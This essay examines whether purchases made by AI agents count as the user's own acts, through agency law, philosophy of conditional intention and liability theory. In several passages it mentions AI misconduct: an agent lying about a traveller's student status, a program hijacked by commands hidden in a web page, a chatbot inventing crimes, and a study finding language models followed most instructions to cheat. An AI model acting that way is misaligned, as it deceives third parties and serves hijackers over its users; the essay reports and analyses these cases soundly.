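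Under the Restatement, a principal can consent to a conflict of interest only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the material facts, and the consent covers a particular act, or a type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. If a software company were the traveller's legal agent, a vague clause in its terms of service would probably not meet these conditions. But the company may well deny that it is the traveller's agent, and *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that providers often use such terms to limit what users can claim.

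That denial might succeed. In *Johnson v Priceline.com*, customers bid for hotel rooms by naming a maximum price, the dates, the area and a minimum star rating. Priceline accepted a bid only when it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference without telling them. The customers said that Priceline was their agent and had made a secret profit. In 2013 a US federal appeals court ruled against them because the facts they alleged did not make it plausible that Priceline was their agent. Their instruction was much like the traveller's, with a condition and a maximum price, and it was not enough to make Priceline a fiduciary.

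This is a problem for treating the company that provides the software as the legal agent, which *Agents Aren't Agents* considers the only plausible solution. It is also hard to say what the company believed about the traveller's wishes, because it may have millions of users and probably no employee has ever read her instruction. The question is therefore about the software again, unless the law does not require anyone to have actually held a belief.

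### Agency law as an analogy

Most recent work on agency law and AI has a more modest aim. Desai and Riedl think that applying agency law directly to software is a mistake. Software cannot consent to a relationship, and the law cannot deter it, as it deters human agents, with the threat of losing money or going to prison. They use agency law "only by analogy", as a list of harms to prevent and goals for engineers to meet. In their earlier paper, they propose training AI agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they are acting for, alongside the usual aims of being helpful, honest and harmless. They also see a close parallel between implied authority and the engineer's problem of incomplete goals. An agent told to buy eggs would normally look for the best price, but it is unclear what it should do if bird flu makes all eggs expensive.

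Kolt also uses agency law to describe problems, including how much discretion an AI agent has and how it interprets instructions. He is less confident about the remedies, because financial rewards may not change how an AI agent pursues its goals, and people may be unable to monitor one that acts very fast or unexpectedly. Desai and Riedl reply that software can be easier to control than people, because an AI agent usually must reach sellers through interfaces that accept only certain requests. A seller's system can require proof of payment before it accepts an order, whether a person or software sends it. This is a fair point about fraud and wild overspending, but such checks would not stop the software in case E, since €310 is an ordinary price and the traveller's card would probably cover it.

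Whichever side is right, the analogy does not settle whether the software's purchase is the traveller's act. Kolt expressly does not address the direct application of agency law. An engineer can build an agent to respect the traveller's limit without deciding who made the purchase if the agent exceeds it.

### A reasonable person in the agent's place

One way to close the gap is to keep the test of authority but drop the requirement that the agent believe anything. A court would imagine a reasonable person who had the traveller's instruction and the information available to the software, and who was bound to put her interests first. It would then ask what that person would have understood her to want. If he would have bought the ticket, the purchase is within the authority she gave.

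Much of this test is already in the Restatement. Section 2.02 refers to a reasonable person in the agent's position, and section 3.09 to what the agent should conclude. The repair would still change the law, which currently requires an agent to hold the belief as well as have good grounds for it. But dropping the requirement of actual belief for software would lose little. That requirement catches the human agent who secretly knows that his principal would object. The nearest equivalent in a program is a stored record of what the user has said, which the reasonable person would take into account anyway. Loyalty would also become part of the standard. A court would have to decide only whether a loyal person could have read the instruction in the same way, not whether the software was loyal.

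Under this repair, much depends on what counts as the agent's position. Suppose the traveller uses a simple program that receives only fares. A person who could see only the fares would have bought the ticket in case B, so she is bound. If she instead uses an AI agent that reads the airline's website, and the page with the fare also warns of the strike, a reasonable person in the agent's position would have held off. Purchases by the more capable agent would therefore count as hers less often. This is less perverse than it sounds, because someone who picks a program that receives only fares has chosen to buy on price alone. A harder case is an AI agent that could have searched for news about the flight but did not. A careful human travel agent would probably have checked, at least if the price looked suspiciously low.

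A more serious objection is that the airline may be left with a loss. When a human assistant acts without authority, the airline can recover its loss from him, but it cannot recover from a program, and the provider may not have promised to pay. The most likely solution is apparent authority. By giving the software access to her airline account and her card, the traveller arguably leads the airline to believe that she has approved its orders. The wording of section 2.03, "an agent or other actor", may leave room for software, though the drafters were probably thinking of people. If courts accepted this argument, the airline could usually hold her to the ticket, as it could under the tool view. The test of authority would still help decide whether the purchase was her own act, and perhaps whether the provider had to compensate her.

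### Authority and the five tickets

In Case A, the traveller asked for a ticket below €300, and nothing suggests that she has changed her mind. The purchase is hers if a person makes it and, on the repaired test, also if a program does.

In case E, if the agent is human, the purchase at €310 is not the traveller's act unless he has apparent authority or she ratifies it. His guess that she would rather pay €10 more than stay at home may be correct, but she gave a figure, and he could have asked. The answer would change if he knew that she treated her limits as approximate, for example because she had previously thanked him for going slightly over one. The same is true of an AI agent under the repaired test, but under the Restatement's own view of programs, the traveller has bought the ticket herself.

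Buying the €3 ticket in case D is probably within the agent's authority, since few people who ask for a cheap ticket would object to a very cheap one. But a human agent sees the price, and the law ordinarily treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows about the business he handles for her. If he realised the fare was a mistake, the airline has a better chance of getting out of the sale than if the buyer had used a program that didn't detect the mistake.

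Agency law separates cases B and C, which the tool view treated alike. In case B, a travel agent who has read about the strike has good reason to think that the traveller would not want a ticket for a flight that will probably never leave, even though the purchase matches her words. He therefore lacks actual authority, and the purchase is not her own act, though apparent authority may still bind her to it. An agent who neither knew nor should have known about the strike would have had authority, and the same distinction applies to software under the repaired test.

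In case C, the traveller no longer wants to go to Lisbon at all, so the ticket is even further from her wishes than the one in case B. The purchase is still hers, because she told nobody she had dropped the trip, and an agent who sees the fare fall to €280 has every reason to believe she still wants him to buy.

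## The act is the principal's when it carries out a conditional intention

In agency law, the evidence of the traveller's wishes is what she has told her agent and what he can reasonably infer from it. On a view drawn from the philosophy of action, what matters is her actual intention. An act is hers if it carries out what she intended to happen in those circumstances, whoever performs it. The traveller decided in advance that a fare below €300 should lead to a purchase, so an agent who buys at €280 is finishing something she began. In the same way, a householder who sets a spring gun, a firearm rigged to go off when an intruder opens the door, seems to have shot the burglar even if the householder was asleep at the time.

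This view includes the link to the principal's will that the tool view left out. The falling branch did not carry out any intention of the tree's owner, but the traveller had a purchase like this in mind. How closely the purchase has to match what she had in mind depends on how conditional intentions work, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Deciding in advance

A traveller who says "If the fare falls below €300, I'll buy the ticket" may be predicting that she will decide to buy when the fare falls, or she may have already decided to buy on that condition. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, calls the prediction the external reading and the decision the internal reading, and counts only the decision as a genuine conditional intention. A traveller who gives an order to buy has made that decision, but one who sets up a price alert usually hasn't, so an agent who bought a ticket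 because of the alert would be deciding for her.

Ferrero builds on Michael Bratman's planning theory, in which an intention both causes a later act and puts pressure on a person to take the necessary steps, to intend only what she believes possible, and to keep her plans compatible with one another. For Ferrero, these demands apply as soon as she forms a conditional intention, which is as firm a commitment as any other but covers fewer circumstances. Even before the fare moves, the traveller should keep €300 available on her card and should not promise to spend June in Oslo.

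### A dry day

Suppose someone says, "I intend to go if it rains." In elementary logic, "if it rains, I go" is false only when it rains and the speaker does not go, so it is equivalent to "either it does not rain or I go". If her intention were simply to make that sentence true, she would fulfil it whenever the sentence was true.

| What happens | "Either it does not rain or I go" | The intention to go if it rains |
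|---|---|---|
| It rains and she goes | True | Fulfilled |
| It rains and she stays | False | Frustrated |
| It stays dry and she goes | True | Neither |
| It stays dry and she stays | True | Neither |

If the day stays dry, the speaker has neither carried out her intention nor failed. Ferrero calls her intention moot. He argues that carrying out an intention is an achievement, and nobody achieves anything just because it doesn't rain. The rain is supposed to provide the occasion for going. Once it can no longer rain, the intention no longer guides her, and she has to think again about what to do.

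His article also discusses a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if the patient is still alive. If she only had to make the sentence "If the patient is alive tomorrow, I will change the dressing" true, she could do it by killing the patient. Ferrero does not rely on this example, because the nurse's professional duties might explain what is wrong with that option. But the example does show that changing the dressing has no special importance in the sentence, whereas it plainly does in the nurse's intention.

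Replacing a conditional intention with its contrapositive causes further trouble. In the posthumously published *Conditional Promises and Conditional Intentions*, Sellars (2023) replies to an objection of this kind by Hector-Neri Castañeda. "If I finish my essay, I visit Bruce Aune" is logically equivalent to "If I do not visit Bruce Aune, I do not finish my essay". But someone who intends to reward himself with a visit does not intend to leave the essay unfinished. Similarly, the traveller does not intend the fare to stay high if she buys no ticket.

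The logical reading still has some defenders. Klass (2009) argues for it in *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, at least as an account of how conditional intentions affect planning. In *Reply to Ferrero*, Ludwig counts a dry day as one way of satisfying the intention, though he and Ferrero agree that this is not a way of carrying it out.

The disagreement matters when an agent acts even though the condition has not been met, as in case E. The fare never falls below €300, so "either the fare does not fall below €300 or I buy" is true whatever the agent does. If the traveller had intended only that, the agent could fulfil her intention by buying at €310, or even at €3,000.

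### Conditions nobody states

The traveller mentioned only the fare, but she would not want the ticket if an earthquake had destroyed Lisbon. Donald Davidson, in his essay *Intending* (1978), pointed out that nobody could list all the circumstances that would make her hold back, so he did not count them as part of the intention. In his view, a genuine condition gives a reason for acting, as when someone intends to leave a party early if the music is too loud. Adding "if I can" only warns the listener that the speaker may fail.

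Ferrero draws a similar line between conditions that make an act possible and conditions that restrict what a person intends. His example is Donna Elvira in Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, who vows to tear out her betrayer's heart if she finds him and he does not come back to her. She cannot take revenge without finding him, and she does not intend to if he comes back. For the traveller, an available seat on the plane makes the purchase possible, while the €300 limit restricts what she intends.

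Ferrero disagrees with Davidson about the restrictions that people leave unstated. He argues that most intentions have a "deep structure" full of conditions, because hardly anyone intends to do anything at all costs. When a person comes to believe that a condition holds, she stops thinking about it, but it remains part of what she intends. In the opera, Masetto intends to beat Don Giovanni if Don Giovanni tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. If Masetto hears that this has happened and then learns that the story was false, he goes back to his conditional intention instead of being stuck with an intention to beat Don Giovanni regardless.

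Ludwig is closer to Davidson. He argues in *What Are Conditional Intentions?* (2015) that an intention is conditional only if the person regards the condition as unsettled, has reason to care about it, and can find out about it in time to act. Someone who intends to run for election if the incumbent does not will try to learn the incumbent's plans, but she will not yet register or raise money. Once she learns that the incumbent is stepping down, she forms a new, unconditional intention to run. What she takes for granted is among her reasons for running, and Ludwig does not count reasons as part of an intention's content.

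In Ludwig's best example, he imagines that he retires on New Year's Day, as planned, because he has saved enough money. He doesn't know that a financial crisis the night before has left his bank unable to pay. He would not have retired had he known, but he thinks it would be astonishing to deny that he retired intentionally. Yet if having enough money were part of what he intended, he would have failed to carry out his intention. In another example, he finds strawberry gelato on his shopping list and cannot remember that it is for dinner guests. He knows what he intends to buy and has forgotten only why, which would be hard to explain if the reason were part of the intention.

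Ferrero, in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*, concedes that he may have put too many background conditions into the content of intentions, and says he has no ready answer. But he thinks Ludwig ties conditions too closely to reasons. A guest at a party in Chicago could intend to leave if the temperature in Jakarta is 76.5°F. Other people could tell whether she had done what she intended, even though the temperature gives her no reason to leave. Ferrero also asks what explains Masetto's return to his original plan if he had replaced it with a new, unconditional intention. Ludwig answers that the person's underlying preferences stay the same, which seems to explain the return just as well.

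Ferrero relies partly on the assumption that an intention without hidden conditions would be an intention to act no matter what. Gillessen (2016), in *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention*, denies this. A man who simply intends to go to the theatre at seven does not thereby intend to go if an earthquake has devastated the city, and it would be irrational for him to infer the second intention from the first. He might readily infer that he intends to go if the sun has set by then, but that is because sunset doesn't affect whether going is sensible. If Gillessen is right, the traveller's intention may not be an intention to buy during a strike, even if it contains nothing about strikes.

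### Conditional intent in court

Criminal courts have had to decide whether a conditional intention is enough for guilt. Many offences require a particular purpose. Under section 2.02(6) of the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's 1962 template for criminal statutes, a conditional purpose satisfies this requirement unless the condition removes the harm the offence exists to prevent. A passenger who takes a suitcase from the airport carousel, meaning to keep it only if it is hers, therefore lacks the purpose required for theft.

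The US Supreme Court considered conditional intention in *Holloway v United States* (1999). François Holloway and an accomplice had stolen cars at gunpoint, and the federal carjacking statute required an intent to cause death or serious bodily harm. The accomplice testified that they had planned not to hurt anyone, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a hard time. The court held, by seven votes to two, that this conditional intent satisfied the statute. The majority thought it very unlikely that Congress meant to exclude the typical carjacker, who threatens violence and hopes not to need it. Justice Scalia objected that, in ordinary English, nobody "intends" to do something on a condition that he hopes will never arise.

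Ferrero's account favours the majority. Masetto hopes that Don Giovanni will leave his fiancée alone, but he has to stay ready to act if Don Giovanni does not, and this readiness is part of having an intention. Gideon Yaffe's *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea* (2004) also applies Bratman's planning theory to criminal law. Klass reports Yaffe's argument that the distinction between guilt and innocence does not coincide with the distinction between conditions a person is actively planning around and conditions he takes for granted.

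*Holloway* supports the idea that a condition does not make an intention any less real. But the court had to decide only what the robbers intended when they took the cars, not whose act it would have been if the accomplice had fired. The second question is closer to the one in the Lisbon cases.

Contract law needs the distinction that Yaffe could do without. Someone who makes a promise she does not intend to keep may be liable for fraud, so courts sometimes have to decide whether an unstated condition made a promise deceitful. In *Hillcrest Center v Rone* (1997), the owner of a commercial building told a tenant that she intended to buy the lot next door for parking, but she intended to buy it only if she found a tenant for a new building there. Alabama's Supreme Court upheld a finding of fraud. She would presumably also not have bought the lot if a flood had destroyed it, but nobody would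 call her dishonest for leaving that condition unstated.

Klass explains the difference by looking at how people plan. He imagines a coffee shop owner, Jones, who agrees to buy the building next door but intends to complete the purchase only if she gets a construction loan. She treats the loan as an open question, which makes it a foreground condition. If she fails to get it and pulls out, she has not changed her mind. She would also reconsider if a Starbucks opened across the street, but she assumes none will, so its absence is a background condition. If one did open and she pulled out, people would say she had changed her mind.

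Thinking of a possibility does not by itself make it a foreground condition. Jones may realise that she would abandon the purchase if someone offered her a million dollars to open a skydiving school, but the thought has no effect on her plans. The traveller keeps June free but has not yet paid for a hotel, so on Klass's test the fare is a foreground condition for her. The flight's departure is a background condition, even if she once thought about the risk of a strike. In case B, the trigger meets the foreground condition but violates a background one.

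### Leaving it to someone else

In all of these examples, people act on their own intentions. Ludwig's election candidate learns that the incumbent is stepping down, forms an unconditional intention to run, and runs. The traveller never learns that the fare has fallen, so she never forms an unconditional intention to buy. If a human assistant buys the ticket, he has that intention, and if a simple program buys it, nobody does. Ferrero thinks that a single intention lasts from beginning to end, but he too thinks it requires the person to act only once she takes the condition to hold. Neither account, as it stands, implies that the traveller carries out her intention to buy when the agent makes the purchase.

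One way round this is to describe the traveller's intention differently. *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?* (Ferrero 2013) treats the object of an intention as a state of affairs, which may include what other people do. Someone who intends to be at a party tonight and does not care how he gets there can succeed even if someone else takes him there asleep. If he wants to impress the other guests by driving up in his new car, a lift from a friend will not do. The traveller's intention is probably of the first kind. She intends to have a ticket if the fare falls below €300, and she does not mind who completes the booking.

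Although this makes the ticket her achievement, it does not quite make the buying her act. Ferrero writes that when one person intends another to do something, the other's action is a separate course of conduct with its own goal. A father who hires a tutor so that his daughter will pass an exam succeeds when she passes, but he has not passed the exam. A simple program has no goals of its own in this sense, so a purchase it makes can more easily be a stage in what the traveller is doing. Ferrero even allows that someone can achieve a goal just by watching events go her way, as long as she is ready to step in. That covers a traveller who monitors her agent, but is harder to apply to one who gave the instruction in March and has not thought about it since.

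The other way around the difficulty is to say that the agent's purchase counts as the principal's. Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) gives this name to cases in which what one person or group does counts as done by another. When a company's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the company files for bankruptcy. He had worked out the idea in *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), where the main example is a group's spokesperson. A spokesperson has that status because the people concerned accept it, much as a piece of paper is money because people accept it as money. Given that acceptance, her speaking in the right circumstances is the group's announcement and does not cause the group to make a further one. The members who maintain the arrangement all contribute to what she does in their name.

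The same could be true of the Lisbon ticket if the traveller, her assistant and the airline all accept that a booking he makes in her name is her booking. But this explanation depends much more on what she has authorised than on what she intended. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) develops Ludwig's idea and bases the whole relationship between principal and proxy on authorisation. The principal transfers to the proxy her power to do a certain thing, and she is the author of what he does only if he stays within the limits of that power. This view therefore leads to much the same answers as agency law, and the traveller's state of mind when her assistant buys the ticket does not matter.

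It also offers little guidance on software. For Garcia-Godinez, a proxy must be an autonomous agent capable of intentions and must accept the role, so someone who uses a map to find a house has not acted through a proxy. A program that resembles the map might still be a tool the traveller uses to carry out her own intention. An AI agent that plans and chooses for itself is less like a map, but it is disputed whether such an agent has intentions or can accept a role.

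### Wayward causes

A person may get what she intended without having carried out her intention. Davidson's standard example is a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows he could do it by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip, and the man falls. The climber's wish caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call such a sequence a wayward or deviant causal chain.

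Conditional intentions can go wrong in the same way. Ferrero imagines intending to leave a party if his nemesis turns up. The nemesis arrives, and at that moment kidnappers carry Ferrero out of the room. He is no longer there with his nemesis, as he wanted, but he has not carried out his intention. If he had left because he mistook another guest for the nemesis, he would have carried out his intention in error.

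Suppose the fare falls to €280 and a fault in the traveller's software makes it order tickets at random, including the return to Lisbon. She has the ticket she wanted at a price she approved, but the purchase is not her act, just as the kidnapping is not Ferrero's departure. For the purchase to be hers, the fall in the fare must at least lead to it because of what she intended. DeMott's late letter of authority fails for the same reason, since the principal's wish played no part in what the agent did.

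There is no generally accepted account of which routes are wayward, and delegation makes the problem harder. The climber could be expected to know roughly how he would drop the man if he decided to, but the traveller deliberately left the method to her agent, so an unusual route is not necessarily wayward. If the agent finds the fare on a website she has never heard of, it has still done what she wanted.

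### Testing the five tickets

On this view, case A is the traveller's act as long as the route is not wayward. So is case D, because €3 is below €300 and she would hardly have ruled out a fare for being too low. The airline never intended to sell a return ticket for €3, so by the same test the offer was not its own act, though a court might still hold the airline to the sale.

Case B closely parallels Ludwig's example of a man who retires without knowing that his bank has failed. If the traveller had been at the keyboard that morning, unaware of the strike, she would have bought the ticket, and nobody would doubt that she had bought it herself. Her larger plan to visit Lisbon may fail, but that does not undo the purchase. Ludwig also describes a man who tries to murder a colleague by sprinkling peanut dust on his sandwich, falsely believing that the colleague is allergic. The murder attempt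 fails, but the man has still carried out his intention to put peanut dust on the sandwich.

On Ferrero's original account, the traveller might have intended to buy a cheap ticket only for a flight that would leave, in which case the agent bought in error. But Ferrero later had doubts about how much belongs in the content of an intention, which makes Ludwig's verdict more persuasive. An awkward consequence of that verdict is that the purchase would be the traveller's even if a human travel agent had read about the strike and bought the ticket anyway, because the test concerns her intention, not his knowledge. Agency law avoids this result by denying that the travel agent had actual authority.

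A defender could use Gillessen's argument to reach the same answer. An agent who knows about the strike has to decide whether to buy during it. He cannot infer that decision from the traveller's plain intention to buy below €300, just as the theatre-goer cannot infer from his plain intention to go to the theatre that he intends to go even after an earthquake. If the agent buys anyway, he is acting on his own decision. An agent who does not know about the strike has no such decision to make and does what the traveller intended.

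Whether the purchase in case E is the traveller's own act depends on why she set the €300 limit. If she intended to go to Lisbon only if it was cheap, the limit restricts her intention, and buying at €310 does not carry it out. This is so even if she never intended to refuse a ticket at €310, because she may have had no intention about that price for the purchase to fulfil. But if she was determined to go in June and €300 was only her guess at a good price, an agent who pays €310 because fares are about to rise might be carrying out her intention. Ferrero distinguishes a goal from the recipe a person expects to follow, and allows that the person can achieve the goal without following the recipe. The traveller's words support the stricter reading, however, so without further evidence the purchase is not hers.

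This position departs furthest from the other two in Case C. The tool view and agency law both make the ticket the traveller's, but she has given up the trip, so the purchase cannot carry out her intention. Philosophers disagree about how firmly an earlier intention should bind a later self, most famously over Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, but she has abandoned hers altogether. Her case also differs from that of someone who regrets a letter after posting it, because no purchase was under way when she dropped the trip. There was only an order that she neglected to cancel. Her neglect is a good reason to make her pay for the ticket, but it does not show that she meant to buy it.

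## The principal answers for the act even if it is not his own

A court could make the traveller pay in case C without calling the purchase her act. Theorists of liability argue more generally that a court can often decide who should bear the cost without deciding whose act it was. They usually assign the cost to whoever set a risky agent to work. Some philosophers defend a moral version, in which that person owes others an explanation, whether or not she also owes them money.

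Under the tool view, the traveller is also bound by purchases she never foresaw, because they count as her acts. A theorist of liability can say she is bound even if a purchase was somebody else's act, or nobody's. This is convenient when the agent is software, because nobody has to decide whether the software has beliefs, intentions or authority.

### Employers and employees

The legal model for this position is vicarious liability, which the Australian judges in *Bird* distinguished from agency. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an employer is liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. Suppose a courier hurrying to deliver a parcel knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist can claim against the courier's company, even though it didn't instruct him to hit anyone and probably told him to drive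 carefully.

For this purpose, an employee is an agent, paid or unpaid, whose principal controls or has the right to control how he does the work. A nephew who books the traveller's flights as a favour might count if she can tell him how to do it, but a professional travel agent who searches and books in his own way probably does not.

The employer's liability ends when the employee embarks on an "independent course of conduct" that he does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A courier who takes a wrong turning is still doing his job, but one who drives the van to the coast for a weekend with friends is not. Because this limit depends on what the employee intends, it is hard to apply to software. A program that misreads its instruction resembles the courier who takes a wrong turning. The closest equivalent to the weekend trip may be a program that a stranger has hijacked, perhaps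 by hiding commands in a web page it reads, because the program then serves the stranger's purposes.

Lawyers often defend vicarious liability on the ground that an employer has control because it can choose, train and dismiss its workers. They also argue that a company that profits from fast deliveries should bear the losses they cause. A third argument, from economics, is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, because that person will then have a reason to prevent it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this person the "cheapest cost avoider".

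These arguments all support holding an ordinary employer liable, but with an AI agent they often support holding different parties liable. The traveller gets the benefit of the Lisbon ticket, but the company that provides the software has most of the control, and who could have prevented a mistake most easily depends on the mistake. Vicarious liability also faces a technical obstacle, because an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and a program that owes no legal duties cannot commit one.

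### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what a person intended or knew. If programs have no intentions, a company could escape those rules by giving an employee's work to a program. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to prevent this. Where a rule requires an intention, courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Alternatively, they could ignore states of mind and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

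Courts already use both methods with human beings, though not everywhere. In *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person who made threats online was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others might well take his words as threats of violence and sent them anyway. Under a purely objective rule, people might be afraid to say things they had every right to say. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. But its users and the companies that build it can be, although this concern seems less serious for purchases than for speech.

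Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, a person could be liable for what an AI agent does on that person's behalf, for carelessness in training or supervising it, or for hosting a program that foreseeably endangers others. They also argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. A company that uses software for work that would make a human adviser a fiduciary would owe its clients the same high standard of care.

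In one of Ayres and Balkin's examples, a user asks a chatbot to list another person's crimes, and it invents several. Asking whether the chatbot acted with malice would be pointless, so they compare it to a defective product. A court would look at how carefully the developers chose the training data, tested the model and built filters. It would judge the user separately if she published the list without checking it.

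Ayres and Balkin write of making companies bear the costs of risk, but their proposal is less severe than that suggests. They would apply negligence, strict liability or a fiduciary's duty, depending on the AI agent's role. A careful defendant still pays under strict liability, but under negligence she pays nothing and the victim bears the loss. The traveller gave a sensible instruction to a product she had no reason to distrust, so she would rarely be liable under a negligence rule.

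Two papers deal with the missing intention in other ways. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. The law would then attribute that conduct to people, without making the system a legal person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law themselves. That might prevent many wrongs, but somebody would still have to pay for the harm done when the design fails.

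### Barring an excuse in California

In October 2025, California's governor signed AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The section applies when a plaintiff alleges that artificial intelligence caused harm and sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" it. The defendant may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

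The word "used" makes the section apply to people like the traveller. Suppose her agent, looking for a fare below €300, falsely tells the airline that she is a student, and the airline sues her in California for the lost revenue. She cannot argue in her defence that the software acted on its own. But the airline must still show that she is liable under some other rule, because the section creates no new liability. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition on this defence as "narrow but targeted".

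She could also argue that nobody would have expected a flight-booking program to lie about her age or occupation. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, and the final text allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A defendant who cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defence may therefore be able to make much the same point by arguing that she could not have foreseen what it did.

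*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that courts would misallocate responsibility if they excused developers by treating harm as unforeseeable just because it came about in a new or obscure way. This seems right where the general kind of harm was obvious in advance. Anyone who builds an agent to find discounts can foresee that it might claim one the user is not entitled to, even if nobody could predict which lie it would tell.

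As of early December 2026, no published court decision appears to have applied the section. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in June that few American rulings of any kind explicitly mentioned AI agents. A court in San Francisco is handling twelve coordinated cases whose plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. These claims rely on traditional product liability, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), so the court may not need to apply the new section.

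The supplier of an agent may also be liable. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports another case, in which a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. The theory was that the software functioned as an agent of the employers who used it, which could make Workday directly liable along with them. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable.

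US senators from both parties went further in autumn 2026, proposing that makers and users of advanced AI models should face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that companies would do more to stop rogue agents if they had to answer for them.

This assumes there is somebody to sue. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that since Roman times the law has dealt with nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. They always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Unlike the traveller, the owner of an abandoned program that is still trading may be hard to identify.

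### A gap in responsibility

The moral version of the position faces the objection that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The buyer of an ordinary machine learns from the manual how it will behave, and so takes over control from the manufacturer. For example, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns the house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

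A machine that learns while it works does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, the parents did not tell it to, and neither could have predicted that it would, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold either responsible. He also thinks society will not give up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons.

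Responsibility depends largely on what a person has to control. The parents decided to let a robot that changes its own behaviour run around near a small child, even though they did not control the gallop itself. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. He dismisses statistics about how often such lifts perform well, because they do not guarantee that a particular lift will. But insurers use such statistics to set premiums, and a person who knows that one machine in a hundred will go wrong has a good deal of control over whether to take the risk.

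Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that responsibility is abundant, because many people are responsible for harm that an AI system causes, and that the difficulty is dealing with them all in practice. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, agrees that there is no gap in culpability but finds gaps in accountability and active responsibility. Someone may deserve blame even though no one can explain what happened or has the task of preventing the next accident.

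There is certainly no gap when a principal deliberately uses an agent to cause harm. In *On Being Responsible*, Blomberg compares two cases. In one, Stringer shoots an enemy himself. In the other, he has the enemy killed through Omar, who acts freely. Blomberg argues that Omar's involvement makes Omar blameworthy too, but does not in itself make Stringer any less so. This helps little with the Lisbon tickets, since the traveller never wanted to harm anyone.

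David Enoch's theory fits her better. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), he begins with what Bernard Williams called agent-regret. Williams's example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and said he was not to blame. Enoch explains this by distinguishing being responsible from taking responsibility. The driver is not responsible for the death, but he may have a moral duty to take responsibility for it, and by doing so he becomes responsible.

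People cannot take responsibility for just anything. If Enoch announced that he was taking responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, the announcement would have no effect, because Jefferson's conduct is too far from Enoch's own agency. Enoch uses the term "penumbral agency" for what lies between that extreme and a person's own acts. It may include what one's country or young children do, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's actions.

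The penumbra plausibly also includes a purchase that the traveller's agent makes in circumstances she never imagined. On this view, the purchase is not her act when the agent makes it, but she may be obliged to make it her own. If she refuses, she commits a fresh wrong, and the purchase remains nobody's act. That may be a reason for the law to impose liability without waiting for her to accept it. Kiener (2025) instead defends a "strict moral answerability" under which people can owe an answer for harm even without fault.

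### Cheating and blame by delegation

Several experiments bear on what happens when delegators do not have to answer for the results. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls. Each roll paid as many cents as the number reported, so it paid to lie. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways:

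| How participants gave the instruction | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Set a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think that examples and goals let people obtain dishonest reports without spelling out the lie. The 15% figure probably understates honesty a little, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead.

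When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. In the die task and a similar task about evading tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. But language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have since been replaced, so the rates may be different now. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instruction.

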